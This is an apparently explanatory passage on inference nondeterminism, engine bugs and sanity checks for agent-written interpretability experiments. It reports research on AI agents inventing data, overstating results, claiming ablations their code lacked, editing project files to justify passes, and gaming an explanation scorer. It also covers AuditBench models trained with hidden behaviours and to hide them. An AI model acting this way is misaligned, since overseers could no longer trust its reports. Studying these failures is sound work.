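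*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a tie in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The gap in the first run is what a single rounding step would produce for logits between 16 and 32, where neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. Two logits that differ by 0.125 give probabilities in the ratio e^0.125, or 1.133, which is the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91.

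Once the runs pick different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and nothing makes them converge again. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes asking a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with greedy decoding. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers.

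The cause was the batch size, the number of texts the GPU processes together. With a small batch, a kernel splits each sum among more processors to keep them busy, and this changes the order of addition. On a shared server, other people's requests determine the batch size. Running the same kernels on the same batch gives exactly the same result.

### Effects on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, accuracy with greedy decoding on AIME'24, a mathematics test, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. In bfloat16, more than 90% of that model's MATH500 answers diverged between configurations, compared with 2.2% with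 32-bit numbers.

The 9-point figure is close to what chance would produce on a test as small as AIME'24. The test has only 30 problems, and the percentage of heads in 30 coin flips has a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Changing the hardware had roughly the same effect as drawing each answer again at random. A single run of a small test with greedy decoding therefore gives a noisy score, even though the method looks exact. Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging several runs with random sampling or using 32-bit numbers, which double the memory and time.

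Engineers have since fixed much of this for people who run their own models. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical. In a speed test, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. SGLang added a deterministic mode the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM also has one, which users have to switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. These kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a system that also removes that difference.

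A deterministic engine with a bug in its attention code will return the same wrong answer every time, so repeatable results don't show that the engine is correct.

### Ekka and the bugs in inference engines

Real bugs of this kind are common. For *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang and studied the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked normal. About 31% of the causes were in the engine's general machinery, 26% in the code for a particular model, 25% in kernels, and 19% in numerical precision alone. Gu and colleagues do not say whether people or models wrote the faulty code.

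In one case, vLLM ran Google's Gemma 3 with a sliding window, which limits attention to recent text, in every layer instead of only some. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. When a prompt asked for the total cost of a food order, the Hugging Face version added 15, 3 and 2 dollars to get a subtotal of 20. The vLLM version worked out the same three prices but then added 15, 15 and 15.

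Ekka, the system that Gu and colleagues built, finds the faulty component by comparing the engine with Hugging Face's version step by step. A language model first works out which parts of the two programs correspond. This is not obvious, because an engine may do in one operation what the original does in three. The language model then writes Python code that rearranges the saved activations so that they line up. For each pair of components, Ekka calculates an error ratio:

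R = ‖engine − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

Here "engine" and "reference" are the two programs' outputs in low precision, "exact" is the reference's output in 32-bit precision, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The real formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The denominator measures how much error rounding causes in a program assumed to be correct. If the engine's only errors come from rounding, R is close to 1.

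Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious and looks for the first component after which they stay high. A single spike usually means the arrays were lined up wrongly. In correct components, the median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and the 99th percentile never exceeded 1.41. In nine known bugs, the faulty component's ratio ranged from 3.13 to 1,094. For the Gemma 3 bug, it was 17.

Ekka listed the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts on 17 real bugs. Within five attempts, it did so for 88% of the bugs. On a subset of nine bugs, its single-attempt rate was 84%, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents that used the same Claude model. A diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also traced four open bug reports to causes that the developers confirmed.

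These figures measure diagnosis after someone has noticed a problem, so they don't show how often Ekka would detect one on its own. Gu and colleagues also used only bugs they could reproduce, and all 17 were in model code or kernels. Ekka is less suited to faults in scheduling or concurrency, which leave no stable difference to trace.

The code that lines up the activations is also AI-written measurement code, and it often went wrong. Ekka's single-attempt accuracy on the nine bugs fell from 84% to 39% without its helper tools and library of worked examples. An accidental mistake in this code tends to cause a false alarm, because wrongly arranged arrays rarely match. Code that copied one array into the other would be far worse, because it would hide real differences. Ekka's instructions forbid the model to make up placeholder data.

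### Bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The first sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The second was a misconfiguration that corrupted the output of some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The third was a compiler fault that, for almost two weeks, affected how Claude Haiku 3.5 picked its most likely tokens. InfoQ does not say whether people or models wrote the code involved.

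According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". An unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, includes safety evaluations among those that missed it. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Average accuracy can hide a fault that affects only some requests. If 16% of requests reach a faulty server where accuracy drops from 80% to 75%, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of a 1,000-question test (about 1.3 points). Comparing the faulty server's activations with reference activations could reveal the fault from a single prompt.

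Anthropic fixed the three bugs and promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. A commenter quoted by InfoQ objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests. Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time about the coding tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes these complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The weights and the API were unaffected, so comparing activations would not have found the cause.

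### Comparing layer by layer

A comparison should start by confirming that both programs use the same weights and token IDs, with any random training features switched off. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends starting with a single token, 32-bit numbers and the simplest version of the attention code. Most porting errors show up in this test. The comparison must then cover longer texts, because a sliding-window error, for example, can only appear once the text is longer than the window.

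The first comparison uses high precision to separate bugs from rounding. If the two programs' outputs differ by 0.001 in 32-bit numbers, the researcher can rerun both in 64-bit. The 29 extra binary digits of precision should shrink a rounding difference by a factor of about 500 million. If the difference stays near 0.001, it comes from a bug.

The next step is to save each layer's output in both programs and find the first layer where the outputs differ and continue to differ in later layers. The bug is in that layer or in whatever produces its input. Later layers will look wrong too, but only because they received bad inputs.

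The researcher then repeats the comparison in the precision that the experiment will use, because some faults appear only at that precision. One of the 17 bugs in Ekka's benchmark was a running total kept in bfloat16, similar to the bug in the kernel that stopped counting at 2,048.

The logits are compared after the layers. AWS Neuron's *Deep dive* describes how an AI agent checks models ported to Amazon's Trainium chips. Both programs receive the tokens that the 32-bit reference chose, so one differing token doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. To pass, the port must meet several conditions, including an error ratio below 1.2 at the 95th percentile and the same top token as the reference more than half the time. Its scores on mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks may then fall by at most 2 percentage points. None of these checks measures safety, so a safety researcher also has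 to use both programs to compute the number that will be published.

### Setting the threshold from a noise floor

The comparison needs a threshold for acceptable differences, and the right value depends on the model, the layer and the number format. In TransformerLens, differences between a correct port and the original have stayed below 0.00005 in 32-bit numbers and below 0.01 in bfloat16. These figures may not suit another codebase.

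A researcher can measure the noise directly by running the reference at two different batch sizes. The weights, code and text stay the same, so any difference between the runs comes from rounding. Two runs at the same batch size would usually give identical results, which would make the noise floor appear to be zero.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 prompts through the reference at batch sizes of 1 and 16, and through the port at batch size 1. For each prompt and layer, the researcher divides the size of the difference in activations by the size of the activations, then takes the 99th percentile across prompts for each layer. The invented results below show a bug in layer 11.

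| Output | Reference against itself | Port against reference | Port ÷ noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | – |
| Layer 5 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Layer 10 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| Layer 11 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8 |
| Layer 20 | 0.8% | 6.4% | 8 |
| Logits | 1.0% | 7.0% | 7 |

A limit of twice the noise floor correctly identifies layer 11. A fixed limit of 0.5% would have raised a false alarm at layer 10, and one of 5% would have missed the discrepancy at layer 11.

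The noise floor can be too low, because a port may use different kernels throughout and so have more rounding differences than a change of batch size causes. Trying the method on a port known to be good shows how much margin to allow. The floor can also be too high if the reference mishandles the dummy tokens that pad shorter texts in a batch, because the resulting error is counted as noise. Using prompts of equal length avoids this problem.

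In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that this can greatly amplify small errors. Even a correct port will then give very different outputs from the original on a few prompts, so the researcher should compare the whole spread of differences with the spread between runs of the original model.

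The final metric also varies with numerical noise. If the original model's refusal rate ranges from 89.6% to 90.3% across batch sizes, a reimplementation that gets 90.1% is within that range, but one that gets 86% needs an explanation.

### When the logits nearly match but the refusal rate moves

Suppose the original model refuses 900 of 1,000 risky requests, and it refuses when its first token is "Sorry" and complies when it is "Sure". A small error in the reimplementation raises the logit of "Sure" by 0.05 on every request. On a request where the original gives "Sorry" a probability of 49% and "Sure" 47%, the reimplementation gives them 47.8% and 48.2%, so it complies instead of refusing.

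If "Sorry" leads by less than 0.05 on 40 of the requests, the refusal rate falls from 90% to 86%. The top token still matches on 96% of requests, and the other logits are unchanged. The port would easily pass AWS Neuron's requirement for top-token agreement. Its mathematics score would probably also stay the same, since few mathematics answers depend on the word "Sure".

Rounding noise of the same size would change the rate less. It would turn some refusals into compliance and some compliance into refusals, and these changes would roughly cancel if similar numbers of requests lie just on either side of the tie. The researcher should therefore compare the two models' replies request by request and count the changes in each direction.

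This count is more sensitive than comparing the two rates. If ten replies change, all from refusal to compliance, the refusal rate drops by 1 point, which is about its standard error. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all ten would go the same way only about one time in 500.

### How interpretability libraries test themselves

TransformerLens used to fit every model into its own single implementation. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, its maintainer Larson (2026) writes that any difference from the Hugging Face version was a hidden source of bugs. The new version, released in April 2026, runs the Hugging Face code and attaches hooks, the points where researchers read or change activations. A short adapter program connects the library's standard names to the parts of each model. The old system still works, but its acceptance tests do not currently run, and TransformerLens' *Contributing*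 warns that changes to it are essentially untested.

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* describes a verification program that people run when they add an adapter, to compare it with the Hugging Face model. The program has four phases, which score the model's outputs, hooks, weight processing and generated text quality, and a model must reach the threshold in each. The guide recommends testing several sizes of a model, preferably with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

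Models now help write these adapters. Larson announced a tool that has Claude draft them, and a copy of the project's commit history on GitCode lists Claude Fable 5 as co-author of an adapter for GLM-4.7-Flash. The adapter's outputs matched the original exactly in a test on a tiny model with random weights. The record marks the real model, which has more than 30 billion parameters, as unverified because it needs bigger hardware. The small test is good evidence that the parts are connected correctly, but weak evidence about faults that depend on size or on trained weights.

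Running the original code also makes it more important to test the hooks and less important to test the output, because a wrapper can produce exactly the right text and still save layer 11's activations under the name of layer 12.

nnterp, a smaller library that also wraps the Hugging Face code, runs four checks whenever it loads a model. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, lists them: activations have the expected shape, attention probabilities add up to 1, changing an activation changes the output, and skipping layers has effects in the right order. The checks proved useful when version 4.54 of Hugging Face Transformers changed what the layers of Llama and Qwen models return. Each layer had returned a tuple, a list whose first item was the array of activations. Now it returned the array itself. Code that asked for the first item no longer got the whole array but only the activations for the first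 text in the batch, and often carried on without an error.

Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments and that nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. Dumas calls these checks sanity checks rather than guarantees. A shape check can't distinguish neighbouring layers because their arrays have the same shape, but the layers can be told apart by comparing the saved array with the one that Hugging Face's own code returns for that layer.

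### Errors that both programs share

All these comparisons assume that the reference is correct. The port and the reference often read the same configuration file, which sets the length of the attention window, the scaling of positions and other options. If the file is wrong, both programs compute the same wrong function. Their activations agree at every layer, the error ratio is close to 1, and 64-bit arithmetic only makes the agreement closer. A library that wraps the reference inherits all its mistakes.

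Giving both programs identical token numbers hides any bug in how they convert text to tokens. For example, one of the open bugs that Ekka diagnosed was a missing token at the start of the text, which lowered Gemma 3's mathematics score in vLLM. A separate test should give both programs the same raw text and compare the token numbers they produce.

That test also passes if both programs leave out the start token, so the researcher needs evidence from outside the shared code. The developer's documentation may give the exact token IDs for a sample conversation. The developer may also have published a benchmark score from its own software. If the port scores well below that under the same test conditions, it has a problem, no matter how closely it matches the reference.

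## Interpretability experiments written by agents

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and activations to work out how it produces its answers, and some teams now have agents write and run their experiments. A researcher who ports a model can check the port against the original, but an interpretability experiment usually has no existing version to check against. If the code is wrong, the team may get a clean plot of an effect that doesn't exist.

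### What Goodfire's agents got wrong

In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire draws on several months of using agents. Its agent, Scribe, works in a notebook, which keeps code, results and plots in one document and lets the agent rerun one block of code at a time. Without a test oracle, the agent must judge for itself whether a result is complete and believable. Goodfire found its agents too optimistic in both judgments.

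The agents sometimes invented data. For example, an agent that couldn't download a dataset might draw the trend it expected the data to show. They also presented weak results as strong ones, such as by building a write-up around the one input in 100 that worked, or by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 measures a classifier's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. If half the test cases are positive, flipping a coin scores about 0.5 and answering "yes" every time scores 0.67. The agents also mistook bugs for discoveries, accepting an accuracy of 100% that came from an error in their own code.

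Invented data is the problem that testing the code is least likely to expose, because the code that analyses the data may be correct. To detect it, someone has to trace the numbers in the plot back to a real file or a real run of the model.

Goodfire doesn't report how often any of this happened, and it expected many of the habits to fade as models improved. Meanwhile, it used other agents as critics. Some review finished experiments, while others watch a session and step in when they see a shortcut. Researchers can also discuss an ongoing session with a second model. In one such case, GPT-5 read the record of Claude Sonnet 4's work and found an error in the experiment code. This shows that a reviewer can find such an error by reading the record, but not how often reviewers would.

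Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as replication. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistake.

The most encouraging result came from an early trial in which Goodfire gave Scribe Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA), the *E. coli* genome, and a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment, in the hope that each stands for one recognizable thing. Goodfire asked only for interesting features related to known biology. Scribe picked out feature 2812, which is active on ribosomal RNA genes. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found the same feature and included it in the Evo 2 paper.

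The trial worked as an informal known-answer test. To pass, Scribe had to load the model, run the autoencoder and line up the activations with the genome correctly, since a shift of a few thousand DNA letters would have put the feature on the wrong genes. But it was one success on one feature, and Goodfire doesn't mention checking whether the agent's model had already learned about the feature from the paper.

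### Reports that don't match their code

Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago studied projects in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to recover the algorithm a model uses. The goal of many of these projects is to find a circuit, the small set of a model's parts that performs one task. Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means disabling a part and seeing what changes.

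In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the early work, Tan (2025) described agents that reported ablation studies their code did not contain. Another agent "validated" a circuit without running the model. It only checked whether each part was on a list it had been given.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. The paper tests it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating published work and half exploring open questions, and people wrote the other 10. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code, results and conclusions were consistent with each other.

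| Project | What the report claimed | What the code or a rerun showed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting acronyms | A correlation of 0.66 | The code used only the first 20 examples; all of them gave 0.72 | MechEvalAgent |
| Working out who receives an object | Evidence that "strongly supports" the circuit | The circuit alone kept −4.2% of the model's performance | Both, the human less specifically |
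| Instructions in several languages | A neuron with an average effect of +0.13 | The figure came from the translation task alone | The human reviewer |
| Erasing concepts (written by people) | Results from probes and simulated attacks | The repository had no code for either | Both |

The acronym error is a typical silent bug. Limiting a loop to 20 examples is useful during development, but readers can't tell from the final number that the limit is still there. In this case the limit made the result look worse than it was, so the agent had no obvious motive for leaving it in.

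Human reviewers found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%). It also reported 51 that the reviewers had missed. Not all of the 51 are wrong results, because the checklist also penalizes flaws such as repeated code. Counting an item as failed if any one of three runs failed it raises the number further. Each project had only one human reviewer, who was an author of the paper.

The full version of MechEvalAgent agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of checks. Agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues let it read only the final report, or read the code without running it. These weaker versions also marked too many checks as failed.

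MechEvalAgent had some of the faults it was meant to find. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally changed the copy without saying so. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used version control to detect any edits. A reviewing agent should get a read-only copy of the code, because an agent that can edit the code can make a broken experiment work and then approve it.

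### Agents that already know the answer

Reproducing a published result is a good test of an agent only if the agent had to discover the result for itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on circuits from six published analyses and explained what each part of a circuit does. Its explanations agreed with the published ones often enough to look competitive with human work.

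One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for this task is among the best known in the field. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about it, with no experiments to draw on, Claude listed the circuit's parts by layer and number and explained what they do. During the analysis, Claude had never mentioned recognizing the task, had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and had even made mistakes, so its reports contained no sign that it had memorized the circuit.

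Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was using the experimental results by mixing them with scrambled versions. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. It is unclear whether accuracy barely changed before that because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

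The published answer may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one part of a small model as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. But when the agent tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time.

A newly trained autoencoder could make Goodfire's trial stronger. Its features would be in a different order, so an agent couldn't find the right one by remembering the number 2812. The researchers could still check the answer, because biologists know where the ribosomal RNA genes are in *E. coli*.

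Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping of the heads from −1 to 1, with higher scores the less the output changed for swaps within a group compared with swaps between groups. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The measure distinguishes expert groupings from random ones, but the experts' low scores make it a crude way to judge a single explanation.

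An automatic score is a problem when an agent can optimize it. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to explain autoencoder features and compared it with Delphi, a standard tool. Delphi scores an explanation by whether a language model can use it to predict which texts and words activate the feature. On 27 features, Delphi's explanations averaged 83.8%, the agent's averaged 81.6%, and human experts' explanations averaged 67.6%.

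For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% at picking out the right texts. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. In another case the agent rephrased its explanation 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain and ran no further experiments. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the scorer. They judged the human explanations better by their own criteria, which doesn't independently prove that the scorer is wrong, but a score that falls when an explanation covers more of the true cases is a poor measure of explanation quality.

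### Shuffled labels for probes

Shuffling a probe's labels costs one extra run, and a little algebra shows why the test is needed. Suppose an agent trains a linear probe on 500 texts, each represented by 4,096 activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" or "false" from the sign of the total. Fitting it perfectly means solving

Xw = y

where X is the 500 × 4,096 table of activations, w holds the weights and y holds the labels as +1 or −1. There are 500 equations and 4,096 unknowns. Unless some texts' activations are exact combinations of the others', a solution exists for every possible y.

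The probe can therefore score 100% in training on labels assigned by coin flip, so its training accuracy is worthless as evidence. On 200 new texts with balanced classes, the expected score is 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points, so anything from 43% to 57% is consistent with chance. If nine texts in ten are true, a probe that always answers "true" scores 90%, so the chance baseline is 90%. Neural networks can also fit random labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to more than 95% accuracy on shuffled labels, but the classifiers did no better than guessing on test images.

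Which bugs this test catches depends on where the program shuffles the labels. If the code accidentally scores the probe on its training texts, the shuffled probe gets 100% and the bug is obvious. But the code might instead use all the texts to pick the 50 activations that best match the labels, and only then set some texts aside for testing. Because the test texts influenced the choice, the probe will seem to predict even random labels, but only if they were shuffled before the selection step. If an agent adds the shuffle just before the final training step, the probe will score 50% and the test will miss the bug.

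Duplicates are easy to miss too. Say half the test texts also appear in the training set. If the code shuffles labels row by row, the two copies of a text get unrelated labels, so memorizing the training copy doesn't help the probe on the test copy, and accuracy stays near 50%. The researcher should instead give each distinct text one random label that all its copies share. A probe that has memorized its training set then gets the repeated half right and guesses on the rest, scoring about 75%.

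*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used random labels to investigate whether a probe that identifies parts of speech is extracting grammatical information from a model's activations or learning the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

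| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe is nearly as accurate on the nonsense task, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that the model represents grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

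*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a metric. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't help predict random labels. Activations can help because they contain the identity of the word, which alone determines the label.

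A researcher can also shuffle labels within groups to rule out a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks every other connection between states and labels. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, so position can't account for their advantage. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

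### Patching, autoencoders and attribution

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one text (the base) and replaces some of its activations with those from another text (the source). If the answer changes, the replaced part matters to it. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, write this operation as IntInv(M, base, source, V), the output of model M on the base when part V takes the value it would have on the source. The definition contains its own test. When the source and the base are the same text,

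IntInv(M, base, base, V) = M(base)

so patching a run with its own activations must change nothing. Code that reads from layer 11 and writes to layer 12 fails this test, and so does code that is one token out because of padding. If both runs use the same batch size and kernels that always add in the same order, the outputs should match to the last bit.

Code that never patches anything also passes a test that requires the output to stay the same, so a second test has to require a change. The researcher takes two texts of the same length, runs the model on the first, and replaces everything one layer passes on, at every position, with the values from the second. In a standard transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), later layers receive no other input, so the output must now match the model's output for the second text. A third test checks that patching a token doesn't affect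 earlier predictions, since these models process text from left to right. For example, patching the sixth token must leave the predictions at the first five unchanged.

A similar identity can test code that uses sparse autoencoders. The autoencoder turns an activation x into features and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them, leaving an error e = x − x̂. Putting x̂ + e back into the model must give the original output, apart from rounding. The test fails if the code takes the error from the wrong text, or rescales the activations for the autoencoder and does not scale them back.

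The identity does not measure the quality of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with random weights satisfies it, and so does one trained on a different layer, because e corrects any error in the reconstruction. To catch those mistakes, the researcher has to leave out e and measure how much worse the model becomes. Switching off individual features gives another exact test. If a feature is inactive on a text, removing it while keeping e must change nothing.

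Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For an image classifier, the result is usually a saliency map that highlights the pixels that mattered. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and made the maps again. The network had lost everything it had learned, so the maps should have changed. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same. These unchanged maps had looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any trained model.

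Looking at the maps was not enough to tell how much they had changed. With a third method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the map's correlation with the original had dropped to about zero when the sign of each pixel's contribution was included.

A researcher can run the same test on an agent's whole experiment by swapping in random weights. If the plot looks the same, the code isn't measuring anything the model learned. It may be reading an old file of saved activations, or the agent may have made up the data. A plot that changes proves less, and an unchanged plot doesn't always mean that the code is faulty or the data made up, since a network's architecture shapes its activations before any training. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects,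 only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backpropagation also passed the test on these images.

### Models with built-in answers

Code that consistently labels layer 11 as layer 12 would still satisfy all the identities above. To catch this error, the researcher could compare the saved activations with the original model's, as when checking a port, or run the experiment on a model whose mechanism is already known.

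In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a compiler of the same name that makes such models. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has four layers. The second marks each letter as "x" or not, the third averages the marks, and the first and fourth do nothing.

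The correct results of a patching experiment on this model are known exactly. If the source text is "aacx" and the code patches the second layer's output at the first letter, the mark there changes from 1 to 0 and the outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. Patching what the first or fourth layer adds must have no effect. Code whose layer labels are off by one will attribute the effect to an empty layer.

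Compiled models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero. Gupta and colleagues made more realistic versions by training ordinary small transformers to follow the same programs. They patched matching parts of the transformer and the program during training, and trained the transformer's output to change as the program's did. They also patched the parts of the transformer with no counterpart in the program and penalized any change in the output. The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 models with known circuits.

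Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five methods for finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two, but they relied mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand and might have got partly wrong. ACDC tied with a version of edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, but the ordinary version of edge attribution patching did badly.

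In safety research, the known answer is more likely to be a behaviour than an algorithm. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gives the 56 versions (14 × 2 × 2).

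An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write many text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or change activations helped in some cases. When one model had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs without such tools and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But on the models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Even when the autoencoder supplied the right clue, the agent did not always use it. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent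 kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

AuditBench therefore tests the whole investigation, including the agent's judgement, so a miss doesn't show that the measurement code was wrong. An agent's new probe or patching script should pass the narrower tests first. Otherwise, a low score could come from faulty code or from another part of the investigation.

### Is planted structure easier to find?

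Researchers planted each of these structures deliberately, using particular methods, and ordinary training may leave structure that is harder to find. The evidence so far supports this worry. Gupta and colleagues found signs that circuits are harder to find in their trained models than in Tracr's compiled ones, even though both follow the same programs. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% to 22.2% depending only on how the developers had trained the models. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the hardest had learned it from example conversations, followed by the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make all 56 AuditBench models easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour arose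 by itself.

Passing a test on planted structure is therefore weak evidence that the same code will work on a natural model, while failing is usually stronger evidence that it won't. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with one task won't do better in a large one. Their own results may include an exception, because their training method left the models with unusually small gradients. That may be why some of the gradient-based methods did badly, and natural models may not have the same problem.

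The planted answer needs checking too. In InterpBench, setting activations to zero showed effects from parts that were supposed to be outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues note that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zeroing may be an unreliable method. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened a smaller set of AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, for how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour, and kept seven. Without that screening, a method could lose marks for missing a behaviour that the model barely showed.

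Kane and colleagues also tested their method on behaviours that nobody had planted. The method trains a small fraction of a model's weights on examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model learns it faster if it already has the tendency. An earlier search through a huge number of prompts had found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

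Training 5% of the weights brought the model to 64% of the full-training score for pretending to have run code, and to 0% for each of the other two behaviours. The method's results matched the prompt search on all three. But only the first answer is firmly known, because the search could miss a prompt for a behaviour that the model has.

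## Evaluation harnesses: runs whose correct score is known

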